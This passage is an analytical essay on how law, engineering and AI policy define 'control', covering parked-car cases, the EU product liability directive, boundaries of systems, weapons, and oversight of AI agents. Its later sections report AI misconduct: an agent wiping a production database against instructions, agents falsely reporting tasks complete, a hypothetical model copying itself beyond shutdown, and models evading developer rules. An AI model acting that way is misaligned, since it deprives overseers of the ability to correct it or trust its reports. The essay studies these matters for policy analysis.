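State courts disagree about when a person in a parked car controls it. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction of a man whom police had found asleep in the driver's seat of a lawfully parked car, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The court asked whether he was using the car merely as shelter, and it listed six factors to consider, including the position of the key, whether the engine was running and whether the person was awake. In *State v. Fleck* (2010), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld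 Daryl Fleck's conviction under a statute that uses the term "physical control" without the word "actual". Fleck was asleep at the wheel in the car park of his apartment building, with the keys in the console beside him, and the car would not start when police later tried it. The court held that the jury could still find that he was in a position to exercise control over the vehicle without much difficulty.

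An engineer would probably not call either sleeper a controller. Fleck was not measuring or correcting anything, and he probably could not have moved the car that night. The legal definition covers him because of the danger that he might wake up and try to drive.

### Control that lasts after the sale

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It defines "manufacturer's control" in two ways. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification of the product or the addition of a component, including a software update. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through somebody else, even if it never uses that ability.

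This second part affects a manufacturer's liability after the sale. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect is due to software within its control, or to the lack of an update necessary for safety. The product's safety is also judged as of the day it left the manufacturer's control, rather than the day it went on the market.

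Suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower in 2027. Two years later, hackers publish a way to disable the sensor that stops the blades. The maker could send out a fix but doesn't, and the mower injures a child. The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the mower was safe when it left the factory, because it could have sent the fix. If a dealer had instead installed its own control software without the maker's consent and resold the mower, the dealer could count as a manufacturer, provided the change was substantial.

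Control can also extend to a service that the product needs. The EU's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, gave the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so it could cover a robotaxi company that builds its own driving software and never sells a car.

A maker that leaves out the update channel lacks the ability that the second part of the definition requires, but a court can still find that a connected mower nobody can patch was defective from the start. In deciding this, the court takes account of cybersecurity requirements and the safety people are entitled to expect.

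No court has applied the definition yet, because the directive covers only products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December 2026", the wording in the European Parliament's summary. The 1985 directive covers products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this by changing the date.

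EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and they may depart from its rules only where it allows. Ordinarily, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time when the product was marketed or was in the manufacturer's control. The directive lets countries keep existing rules that remove this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product. The owner of a mower may therefore win in one country and lose in another, even though "manufacturer's control" means the same in both.

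### What each test requires

| Test | What the person must have or do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Possess the power to direct a company's management and policies | Power held |
| Agency and employment | Have the right to direct the agent or the work | Power held |
| Command responsibility | Be able to prevent or punish crimes, and fail to do so properly | Power held but not properly used |
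| State responsibility, effective control | Direct the operation in which the violation occurred | Power used for a particular operation |
| State responsibility, overall control | Help plan a group's military activity, besides supporting it | Power used in general |
| GDPR | Decide why and how to process personal data | Purpose set |
| Drink-driving law | Be in a position to operate the vehicle | Physical position |
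| EU product liability | Make or allow a change, or be able to supply updates | Power used or power held |

The sorting is rough, because courts often use one kind of evidence to prove another. A shareholder's past dealings with a company help show what power the shareholder has, and a sleeping driver's position matters because of what the driver might do next. Still, the sorting shows where a company could go wrong by treating "control" as one thing. A business that never exercises its right to direct contractors may still be an employer, and one that never looks at personal data may still be a data controller.

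### Why the definitions differ

The simplest explanation for the different definitions is that legislators and courts choose each one to deal with a particular problem. Congress was afraid of people who hide behind others. Those people could have stayed just below a fixed percentage of shares, so an open standard made sense even though it left companies unsure whether they met it. US tax law uses a fixed threshold instead, allowing a group of companies to file a joint tax return only if its members are linked by at least 80% of the voting power and value. Laster explains that Congress was trying to protect tax revenue there, and a fixed threshold does that well enough.

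Purpose also explains why the law sometimes requires less than control. After finding that Serbia was not responsible for committing the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice considered whether it had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. The court looked at Serbia's capacity to influence the killers, which depended partly on its political, military and financial links with them. The duty began when Serbia learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The court did not require proof that Serbia could have stopped the massacre. It found that Serbia had violated the duty because it had means of influence and "manifestly refrained from using them". Serbia's links with the killers obliged it to try to stop the massacre, even though they were too weak to make the killing Serbia's own act.

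The Tadić judges would have objected to part of this reasoning. They thought that "logically" the same conditions must apply whether a court is classifying a war as international or holding a state responsible, because both questions depended on whether the fighters were acting for the state. The ICJ replied that logic doesn't require this, and that the amount of involvement that makes a conflict international can differ from the amount that makes a state responsible for a specific act within it. The courts disagreed about what classifying a war depends on. The tribunal's demand for a single test is sound if classification depends on whose agents the fighters are, but two tests are consistent if it depends on how deeply a foreign state is involved. The ICJ left open whether overall control was the right test for classification, so its position doesn't require the tribunal to have been wrong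 about Tadić's conviction.

Company law in Delaware is a test of this explanation, because its definition of control changed after the purpose did. Delaware's courts traditionally considered all the sources of a person's influence. In the 1930s they found that Charles Guth dominated the confectionery company Loft as its president, although he probably owned only about 11% of the stock. Later judges and commentators worried that loose definitions let weak shareholder lawsuits continue, and in 2025 the state legislature adopted a stricter one. A person with less than a majority now needs at least a third of the voting power, among other requirements, to count as a controlling stockholder, so Guth would not qualify. Laster thinks the change departs from more than a century of law, though he is not neutral, since he has decided such cases as a judge under the older approach. But in his account,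 both sides chose a definition for its effect on lawsuits.

Some cases fit the explanation badly. California's consumer privacy law covers businesses that decide why and how to process personal data, as well as related companies under common control. It defines common control in terms borrowed from company law, including the phrase "controlling influence". Laster counts thirty other states that have passed or are adopting comprehensive privacy laws with the same definition, though he leaves them out of his comparison because he considers their purpose too different. So definitions also spread because drafters copy them. Purpose is still the best guide to what a test ought to require, but the legislature may not have considered it.

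### One AI system under several laws

These differences cause difficulty when several branches of law apply to one machine, because each can treat a different party as having control. For example, a delivery company might lease driverless vans with cameras that record the street. The maker updates the driving software, and a contractor employs the remote assistants. The delivery company may be a data controller if it decides why to keep the recordings, and the maker may be another if it uses them to train its software. The maker has control for product liability. The contractor is the remote assistants' employer, unless the delivery company has enough right to direct their work.

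Critics of purpose-built definitions can go further, because some of the answers conflict. If the delivery company trains the remote assistants itself, watches their work and dictates how they respond, it probably makes the vans safer, but it also strengthens the case that it is their employer, which gives it a financial reason to supervise them less. Drink-driving law creates a similar problem for private cars. Someone who has been drinking and lets a fully automated car drive them home is arguably acting responsibly. SAE International would call them a passenger, but if they sit in the driver's seat, a court that follows *Fleck* might find them in physical control, unless the state has changed its statute for automated cars.

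Gaps are the more serious problem. Suppose a shopkeeper's stock-ordering software agent spends $50,000 on goods nobody wants. The EU directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that aren't used for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover the wasted money. US agency law doesn't treat the program as an agent whose principal must answer for it. The *Restatement* regards programs as instruments of their users, so the shopkeeper is probably bound by the orders. The shopkeeper can still sue the developer for breach of contract or negligence, but the developer's ability to update the program at any time doesn't strengthen either claim.

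Most of the supposed contradictions arise because the laws address different questions. The delivery company can control the data while the maker controls the software, and neither law requires one company to control both. The European Union's product liability directive also allows for overlap. It leaves data protection law and ordinary claims in contract or negligence untouched, and where several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Where laws share a purpose, their definitions tend to agree. Laster compared US statutes on securities, utilities, banking, insurance and foreign investment that aim to reach the people actually in charge and to curb unfair dealing, and found that all of them take actual influence into account. He chose those statutes because they shared a purpose with the company law he was defending, so his survey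 provides little evidence about laws written for other reasons.

A single legal definition of control would probably make matters worse. A definition broad enough to cover Fleck, asleep in his car, could make a state responsible for every crime of a militia it might have restrained. One as narrow as effective control could let a company avoid the GDPR by leaving the details to a contractor. The objection therefore gives little support for a single definition, but it is a good argument against carrying a finding from one branch of law into another.

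The reply works less well against the perverse incentives and the gaps. A legislature can remove an incentive by providing, for example, that supervising contractors for safety does not by itself make a company their employer, but only once somebody has noticed the conflict. Rules for sharing liability among several parties with control don't help when no party meets the test for control. The EU directive recognizes that people harmed by a defective product may find nobody they can hold liable under it, and provides that member states "may" compensate them through a national scheme, preferably without using public money.

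## How the boundary drawn around a system changes the answer

The two courts that disagreed about Bosnia considered the same army and government, but they drew different boundaries around what might have been controlled. The International Court of Justice looked for control of a particular operation, while the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for control of the armed group as a whole. Engineers also draw a boundary whenever they model a machine. Everything inside it is the system, and the environment is everything outside that acts on the system or that the system acts on.

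Moving this boundary can change who controls a system, and whether anybody does, even if nothing physical changes. Two people can therefore agree on every physical fact about a machine and still disagree about who controls it. One more equation shows this for the heated room.

### Adding the weather

In the earlier model, temperatures were relative to the outdoor air, so the weather did not appear in the equations. To include it, this model uses the actual temperatures of the heater (*H*), the room (*R*) and the outdoor air (*W*) in degrees Celsius. As before, *u* is the heater's power in kilowatts and time is in hours.

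$$H' = -2H + 2R + 20u$$

$$R' = H - 2R + W$$

$$W' = 0$$

The first two equations describe the same flows of heat as before. The third means that the heater has no effect on the weather, which for simplicity stays constant until a new day brings a new value of *W*. With three state variables, the rank test needs three columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}B&AB&A^2B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}20&-40&120\\0&20&-80\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

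The bottom row contains only zeros because no heater setting affects the outdoor temperature, directly or through the room. The rank is 2 and the test requires 3, so the enlarged system is uncontrollable. The heater and the room passed the same test when the weather was not part of the model.

The tenant would notice no difference. Setting the rates of change to zero gives the power that holds the room at 20 °C:

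$$u=\frac{20-W}{10}$$

The room needs 1 kilowatt of heat when it is 10 °C outside and 2 kilowatts when it is 0 °C. A thermostat with a 2-kilowatt heater can therefore hold the room at its target at any outdoor temperature from 0 to 20 °C.

Both results are correct. The rank test requires inputs that can bring all three temperatures to any chosen values, and no heater can do that to the outdoor air. Engineers also use a weaker test, called output controllability, which covers only the quantities that matter to the user. If the room's temperature is the only output, the test uses only the middle row of the matrix. That row has two nonzero entries, and one is enough to pass.

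The landlord can't change the outdoor temperature but can work it out. If the heater runs steadily at 1 kilowatt and the room settles at 15 °C, it must be 5 °C outside. A control claim should therefore list the outdoor temperature as information the landlord has, not as something the landlord controls.

Moving the boundary can also change who is in control. In the table, the landlord has again locked the thermostat in a box and kept the key.

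| Counted as the system | What reaches it from outside | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Heater and room | Commands to switch on or off | The thermostat |
| Heater, room and thermostat | The target temperature | The landlord |
| Heater, room, thermostat and landlord | Complaints, electricity prices, housing law | No single person, though a housing inspector may have some control |
| Heater, room and weather | Commands to switch on or off | Nothing, according to the rank test |

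Even the definition of "system" varies. Chin and colleagues, who also use a thermostat as an example, treat the room as the "proximate environment", the part of the surroundings the system is meant to influence, and the weather as the "wider environment". They point out that cybernetics, the field Ashby worked in, counts the room as part of the system. Engineers from the two traditions could agree on all the physical details and still disagree about whether the room is part of the system.

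### One person in three roles

Baum and Laux's imaginary car raises the same problem for human roles. The person in the car is in the loop for lane changes, which they must confirm, and on the loop for routing. They can only set emergency braking in advance.

The process could also be a whole drive to the airport. The car can't get there without the person if the route includes a motorway exit that requires a lane change, but it can if the route needs no lane change. The person is not in the loop for "driving to the airport", because the car sometimes gets there without them. They are not on the loop either, because that would require the car to get there by default every time. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person's status depends on how one delimits the decision process. The airport example suggests that a process can be too broad for either label to fit. A carmaker could still advertise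 "a human in the loop" because the car needs a person for lane changes, but that would not help someone injured because the car braked too late.

Courts also have to decide where a system's boundary lies. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee must approve every loan, there is a person in the loop for lending. But Baum and Laux cite a case about the credit agency SCHUFA in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the score is the decision, there may be no person in the loop, even though the employee still approves every loan.

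### An attack with exceptions

Smith found a harder case in cluster munitions, which split into many small bombs. The bombs from a basic cluster munition might explode at any time and on anyone. More advanced bombs are each designed to detect and attack a single target, and their electronics can destroy or deactivate them. The pilot can't turn these restrictions off, and Smith imagines adding further ones. A bomb might deactivate itself if it lands near a hospital marked on a map or detects a small person, or it might explode only if a certain kind of vehicle passes.

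Each addition looks like a limit on an attack that a human began. But with enough additions, the pilot releases the bombs over a wide area and the bombs select what to hit. Smith argues that a human launch with automated exclusions may be hard to distinguish in practice from a machine starting a series of separate attacks.

His other example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into the enemy radars it finds. If the whole flight counts as the attack, a person started it at launch, and the machine only avoids hitting things that aren't radars. If only the dive onto one radar counts, the machine started it. Smith thinks either description is arguable.

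The choice of boundary matters for "meaningful human control". Its original proponents required at least adequate information, a positive action and accountability for each attack. A person who launches a Harpy takes a positive action for the whole flight but not for the particular dive, and may know nothing about the radar it hits.

The difference between the two descriptions matters when a sensor fails. A bomb that explodes unless it detects a hospital will explode if its sensor is dead, whereas a bomb that explodes only if it detects a tank will not. A machine that starts attacks sounds worse than one that limits them, but it is the safer design when the sensor fails. The Harpy is closer to a machine that starts attacks, because it dives only when it finds a radar.

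Smith would draw the boundary more widely, treating soldiers as parts of a weapon system instead of its users and including the designers and the rest of the military. His main question is whether that larger system can stay robust when a human or a machine fails. People who trust a weapon to spare unlawful targets may be more willing to launch it, so even a restriction that works can shift authority to the machine. This effect is easier to see with the wider boundary than from the cockpit.

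### Starting from the goal

Most statements about control name a controller and a thing it controls, and the difficulty with boundaries is deciding what that thing includes. Chin and colleagues start from the goal instead. They separate the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system* it uses to achieve that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community. A goal is a state of the world that the entity wants, or a set of such states. Goals must be plausible, reliably achievable and not a foregone conclusion. This excludes travelling faster than light, which isn't plausible; winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably; and making the sun rise, which will happen whatever people do.

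Their example of a delivery company illustrates the four conditions for control. The company wants to deliver parcels cheaply and on time. If snow closes a road, its control loop has to detect the closure, and the company must reset its goals by choosing another form of transport or cancelling the delivery. The company has enough variety only if another form of transport is available. The drivers' goals matter where they overlap with the company's. Drivers have to want to arrive on time, at least while they are working, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also want to learn the guitar. When any of these conditions fails, the company loses some control.

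The entity and the system can overlap. Chin and colleagues cite the Apollo programme, in which the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon and achieved it with up to 400,000 workers. The country was both the entity and a large part of the system.

In this account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The driver decides how to steer and the company decides where the parcels go, so each can control their own goal without controlling the other's. Someone can also lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, as when a shepherd with a good dog moves a flock without controlling every sheep.

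This solves the problem of the weather, because the landlord's goal is only a room at 20 °C, which the heater can achieve on most days. The enlarged system fails the rank test because the test also requires control of the outdoor temperature, which was never part of the goal.

A weakness of this account is that an entity can appear to gain control by wanting less. Suppose a town hands its water supply to an AI system that nobody there understands, and over the years people stop asking for anything the system doesn't already provide. The town then achieves all its goals. Chin and colleagues could reply that the town has lost some of its ability to set goals, since they count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure of that ability. But then somebody has to judge which goals are productive, and the definition doesn't settle that.

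Some social theorists would reject the account altogether. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it, and recommend "attunement" to how the system already works. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement mostly means observing a system and shaping its conditions, which is how a company influences its drivers through rules and bonuses. The disagreement is partly about what to call this, but Chin and colleagues have a practical reason for calling it control, because without the word it is harder to distinguish a government that can still steer its economy from one that can't.

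### Losing the AI or losing the outcome

Chin and colleagues object that writers on "loss of control" usually mean losing control of the AI itself, when people ultimately care about things like a reliable food supply. The main definitions do refer to control of the AI itself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop directing important matters themselves.

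*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the report's previous edition with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is concerned with humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". One example in the paper is a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This fits the code's definition, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but not the previous edition's, because people easily regained control.

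California law refers to loss of control of an AI model without defining it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control of such a model that causes death or bodily injury. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a user persuades a model to ignore its developer's rules, and the model then does exactly what the user wants. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether evading only the developer's control meets this part of the definition.

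Whether a stolen model counts as a loss of control depends on whose control the definition refers to. If the model works perfectly for the thief, somebody still controls it, so it falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so the stolen model does meet that definition.

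All these definitions concern control of an AI. Chin and colleagues' definition gives different results, as one of their own examples shows. When people flood the courts with fake evidence made with AI, the AI systems may be doing what their users ask, so nobody has lost control of them. But the courts may lose control of their own work if they can't check documents as fast as the fakes arrive. In the opposite case, a model copies itself to a server that nobody can shut down, then does nothing else. That could meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition. The developer has failed to contain its model, but food still reaches the shops, the courts still work, and other people have not yet lost control of anything they care about.

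Neither approach is better for every purpose. It is useful to know about an escaped model before it does any damage, but a definition based only on outcomes would not cover it until afterwards. A definition based on the AI leaves out the courts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly addresses this by including scenarios in which people passively cede control, but its definition still applies only when AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.

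Broad definitions also have drawbacks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its safeguards has technically caused a loss of control. An emergency service could not respond to every such event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition because it limits the response to catastrophic cases. Definitions of loss of control therefore vary with their purpose, much as legal definitions of control do.

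Stix and colleagues try to keep the whole range by dividing it into degrees. They call an event a "deviation" if it does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control if it is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Their chart plots severity against persistence but uses the same cost estimate for both, so it can't show a disaster that is severe but brief. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a US government threshold for events of national importance. A loss of $1 billion would therefore be a deviation, though it could ruin a small country. As with Chin and colleagues' levels, the result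 depends on whose losses are counted.

The environment matters even when the definition concerns only the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of the setting that affect the risk:

- how critical the connected systems are
- what resources and channels the AI can reach
- what it has permission to do

The same model may be harmless in a closed test and dangerous with access to a cloud computing platform. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. The models were connected to a larger environment than the testers had in mind.

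### Who gets to draw the line

A critic could say that control becomes meaningless if it depends on the boundary. A company could draw the boundary around the whole service to claim control when it wants customers to trust its product, then around one component to deny control when somebody gets hurt. The dispute between Waymo and Senator Markey's staff over remote assistants was partly about where to draw such a boundary.

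A boundary is a claim about the world that can be false. The equation *W′* = 0, for example, means that the heater doesn't warm the outdoor air. Anyone who describes an AI test as closed is claiming that nothing gets out, which investigators can check. A claim of control also has to state what someone controls, so a company can't quietly use one boundary in an advertisement and another in court. But it can still openly choose a boundary that suits it.

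A better reply is that the boundary should depend on the harm at issue. In a method called systems-theoretic process analysis, safety engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the people and machines whose actions could cause them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this method to AI companies and looks for four ways control can fail. A controller may act wrongly despite having correct information, or because its information is wrong or late. It may also give the right command, but the command may never reach the process, or the process may receive it and not respond as expected.

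In Austin, the harm to prevent was a car hitting a child beside a school bus. The remote agent's answer and a delay in updating the software could both contribute to that harm, so both belong inside the boundary, whatever Waymo calls the agent's role. If the software is treated as the controller, it acted on wrong information from the agent, but if the agent is treated as the controller and the pictures were clear, the agent acted wrongly on correct information. The boundary changes how the failure is classified, but Waymo has to deal with the same wrong answer in either case.

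Someone still has to choose which harms to count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats only AI developers and their executives as stakeholders. Its six losses include intellectual property, reputation, revenue and human control over the company's own infrastructure and code. Injury to someone outside the company counts only through the damage it does to the company's reputation, ethical standards or legal position. That may be reasonable for an internal exercise, but a regulator who adopted the resulting boundary would be protecting developers and their executives rather than the public.

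The reply can also become circular. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the view that loss of control is itself a harm, alongside loss of money or life. Many people would agree, since they would object to losing their say over their own affairs even if a machine managed those affairs well. But if loss of control is the harm, it can't determine where to draw the boundary, because we need the boundary to establish who has lost control of what. Somebody has to specify what people should still be able to decide, which is close to asking which goals they should be able to set.

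A boundary that follows the harm could also grow without limit, since almost everything contributes a little to an accident. A workable rule is to include whatever somebody could have changed in time to prevent the harm, and to treat the rest as disturbances. The weather then stays outside the heating system, but a landlord who has to keep the tenant warm must still buy a heater powerful enough for cold days. The five other vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin stay outside Waymo's system too, although its cars have to cope with drivers who behave like that. The rule doesn't excuse a company that chose not to make a change earlier. If an engineer could have made the car wait whenever its software had low confidence about a school bus, the decision not to do so belongs inside the boundary, even if the engineer made it months before the car reached East Oltorf Street.

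## Control exercised in advance

An engineer whose earlier decision could have kept the car from passing the bus in Austin was not necessarily controlling the car that morning. Every design decision affects what a machine does later, so if having such an effect counted as control, whoever designed a lift in 1970 would still be controlling it today.

Baum and Laux count a choice made beforehand as human involvement in a running system only if it meets three conditions. Someone must make the choice during the system's working life and direct it at decisions the system is making. The choice must concern a particular use, not just the system's behaviour in general. People must also be able to see what the system then does and revise the choice. Baum and Laux give most weight to revision, and they classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design.

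### A landmine, a timer and a spending limit

A factory decides how much pressure will set off a landmine before anyone knows where the mine will lie, so that decision has none of the marks of control. The soldier who arms the mine beside a particular path comes closer to control, because the mine is now in service and the soldier has picked this path for a reason. But the soldier then walks away and cannot learn who is coming or change what the mine will do. A radio switch would let the mine's owner turn it off, but without a view of the path, the owner would have little reason to do so at one moment rather than another.

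The tenant with the cold room might plug the heater into a timer that switches it on at six and off at eight. The timer is open-loop control, but it still has all three marks, because the tenant sets it for this room, notices that evening whether the room is warm, and changes the hours if it isn't. The tenant completes a feedback loop that makes about one correction a day. That loop would not exist if the manufacturer had fixed the hours, and it is broken if the tenant sets the timer and then goes away for three months.

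The shopkeeper whose ordering agent spent $50,000 on unwanted goods could have given it a limit of $2,000 a week. This is control in advance if the shopkeeper picks the figure for this shop, looks at the purchases and can change the limit. If the developer builds the same limit into the product for every customer, the limit protects the shopkeeper equally well, but it is part of the product's design rather than control by the shopkeeper.

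The amount the agent can waste before anyone notices also depends on how often the shopkeeper checks. With a check every week, it can waste at most $2,000, and with a check every four weeks, $8,000. The worst loss is the weekly limit multiplied by the number of weeks between checks, so halving either one halves the loss. The limit controls only the amount, so the agent can still spend it on the wrong things.

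Having the marks doesn't make a choice a good one. A limit of $1 million a week would have them too.

### The supervisor's five jobs

The idea that people can direct a machine without operating it is much older than AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked on remotely operated undersea machines in the 1970s, developed it under the name supervisory control. In his account, the human supervisor has five functions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical "secretary agent".

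A woman who leads a research group hands her work email to this agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges or declines meetings and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. In Sheridan's scheme, she plans what the agent should do and teaches it by configuring and prompting it. While it works, she monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Afterwards she learns what to do differently next time.

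Monitoring is the weak point in a user's control of an AI agent that handles her messages and meetings. If she approves every message before it goes out, she is still handling her own correspondence, with more steps than before. If she looks only at monthly totals, she can see how many meetings the agent declined but not whose they were. People are also bad at watching automatic systems for long, because their attention drifts and they get used to small anomalies. Baum and colleagues conclude that most useful oversight has to happen before the agent acts, through planning and teaching, or after it has finished, through learning. They call this anticipatory oversight. They mean it to supplement live intervention, and one of its tasks is to specify when a live intervention should happen.

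Managers already work like this. The management writer Peter Drucker advised them to set goals and limits, leave the subordinate alone, and assess the work afterwards. But a human secretary learns what the professor cares about over years in the department, and the professor can ask whether the secretary sees why a student's request matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to learn this way, and that asking it such questions isn't a reliable check. They may overstate the difference, since language models absorb a good deal about academic manners from their training data. But the researcher can't tell which parts the agent has absorbed, and correcting it in conversation doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently next week. She therefore has to write down much that a human secretary would already know.

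### Near and distant reasons

What she has to write down depends on a theory of meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The theory sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

A system tracks a person's reason if a change in the reason would change what the system does. The thermostat tracks the tenant's wish for 20 °C, because it behaves differently when the tenant turns the target down to 18 °C. Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A landmine can easily meet the tracing condition, since its designer knows exactly what it does to people. It fails the tracking condition because it explodes under a child just as it would under an enemy, even though a soldier has strong reasons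 not to kill a child.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished near ("proximal") reasons from distant ("distal") ones. A near reason bears on a single action about to happen, such as braking for a pedestrian. A distant reason is a plan, value or commitment that covers many actions. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the tenant wants the room at 20 °C because people live in it, but if everyone moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat will keep warming an empty flat.

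Baum and colleagues rest their argument on this difference. Suppose the secretary agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a reasonable immediate reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are requests for supervision. The researcher takes her duty to her students very seriously and would have objected, but nobody checking the refusals one at a time would find a mistake. In another of their examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. Each recipient had a plausible claim to see it, but together the forwards spread confidential work far more widely than she would allow.

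The theory doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. Herman Veluwenkamp has argued that they must be good reasons, not just whatever moves the user. But he also points out that if a good reason is a reason for everyone, tracking it doesn't tie the system to anyone in particular. Baum and colleagues answer that the researcher's reasons come from her roles. She owes these students supervision because she is their supervisor. This answer works for her, but it limits the account to cases where somebody holds an identifiable role, and the paper doesn't cover systems with several people in charge or an institution in place of a person.

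### An agenda for the secretary

The researcher's written reasons form what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It contains purposes, limits on what the agent may do, values to weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. For the secretary, it might give students priority over journalists and forbid the agent to send unpublished work outside the group. It might also require the agent to ask before declining the same student a second time.

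Many of these instructions are defaults with exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore object to software that reduces an agenda to a closed list of rules.

An agenda also needs something to make it effective. Training can make the agent respond to its contents, restrictions in the agent's software can block certain steps, and outside barriers can stop an action whatever the agent tries to do. A shopkeeper who writes "spend no more than $2,000" into the agent's instructions relies on the agent to comply, unless the shopkeeper's bank refuses larger payments.

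The researcher then works in a cycle. She specifies the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated messages, and the agent acts. Afterwards she compares the record of its actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. The comparison often reveals a commitment she had never put into words, as the pattern of declined students would. This weakens the paper's claim that distant reasons must be in place before the agent starts. In the first weeks, she will add some of these reasons to the agenda only because the agent has already acted against them, so a new deployment depends heavily on review after the event.

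The cycle works only if the researcher can read the records, which she could not do with a million machine-written justifications. Her revisions must also reach the agent before the next inspection, or she will be judging behaviour from before the change. There was the same doubt about whether behaviour observed in Waymo's cars predated the school bus update.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which the arrangement can fail. The declined students could be a result of any of them.

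| Failure | What goes wrong | How the students lose their meetings | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never wrote that supervision takes priority | The researcher |
| Translation | The software can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | It reduces her priority to a search for the word "supervision", which few students use | The company that supplies the agent |
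| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda | It has her priority in usable form and declines the students anyway | The company that supplies the agent |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | The log shows the pattern, but she doesn't read it | The researcher, or the supplier if the log is unreadable |

Each kind of failure looks the same to the researcher, but rewriting the agenda fixes only a failure of specification. A failure of inspection rarely causes the original problem, but it lets another failure continue for months.

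Current agents probably don't meet these conditions, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a 2026 study in which researchers attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that a task was complete when it wasn't, a particular problem here because an overseer who trusts the agent's report will inspect a false record. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if those uses need anticipatory oversight that current technology can't support. They leave open whether going ahead would break Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight matched to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. They also leave to later research how well real users write or revise such an agenda, which nobody has yet tested.

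### When nobody saw it coming

No agenda covers every situation, and Baum and colleagues don't require one to. The researcher writes down what she can, and the agent asks her when it meets something new. Asking helps only if the agent notices that something is new or important. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which language models handled clearly laid out moral problems well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details when the description also included irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better, though the researcher would still have to check.

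Revision protects only later manuscripts, because nobody can call back a draft that has already gone to a rival group. For harms that can't be undone, a firm prohibition is safer than a value the agent has to interpret. She could bar the agent from attaching unpublished work at all, though she would then sometimes have to send a file herself.

Suppose she does everything well and a confidential draft still gets out, through an exchange that nothing in the earlier records suggested. Many philosophers would see a "responsibility gap" here, because nobody foresaw the leak or was at fault. Baum and colleagues think she still has to answer for it, so the collaborator whose work leaked can demand an explanation. If she can justify or excuse what she did, she deserves no blame, but she can't refuse to reply on the ground that she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept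 that Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's four authors, had developed earlier.

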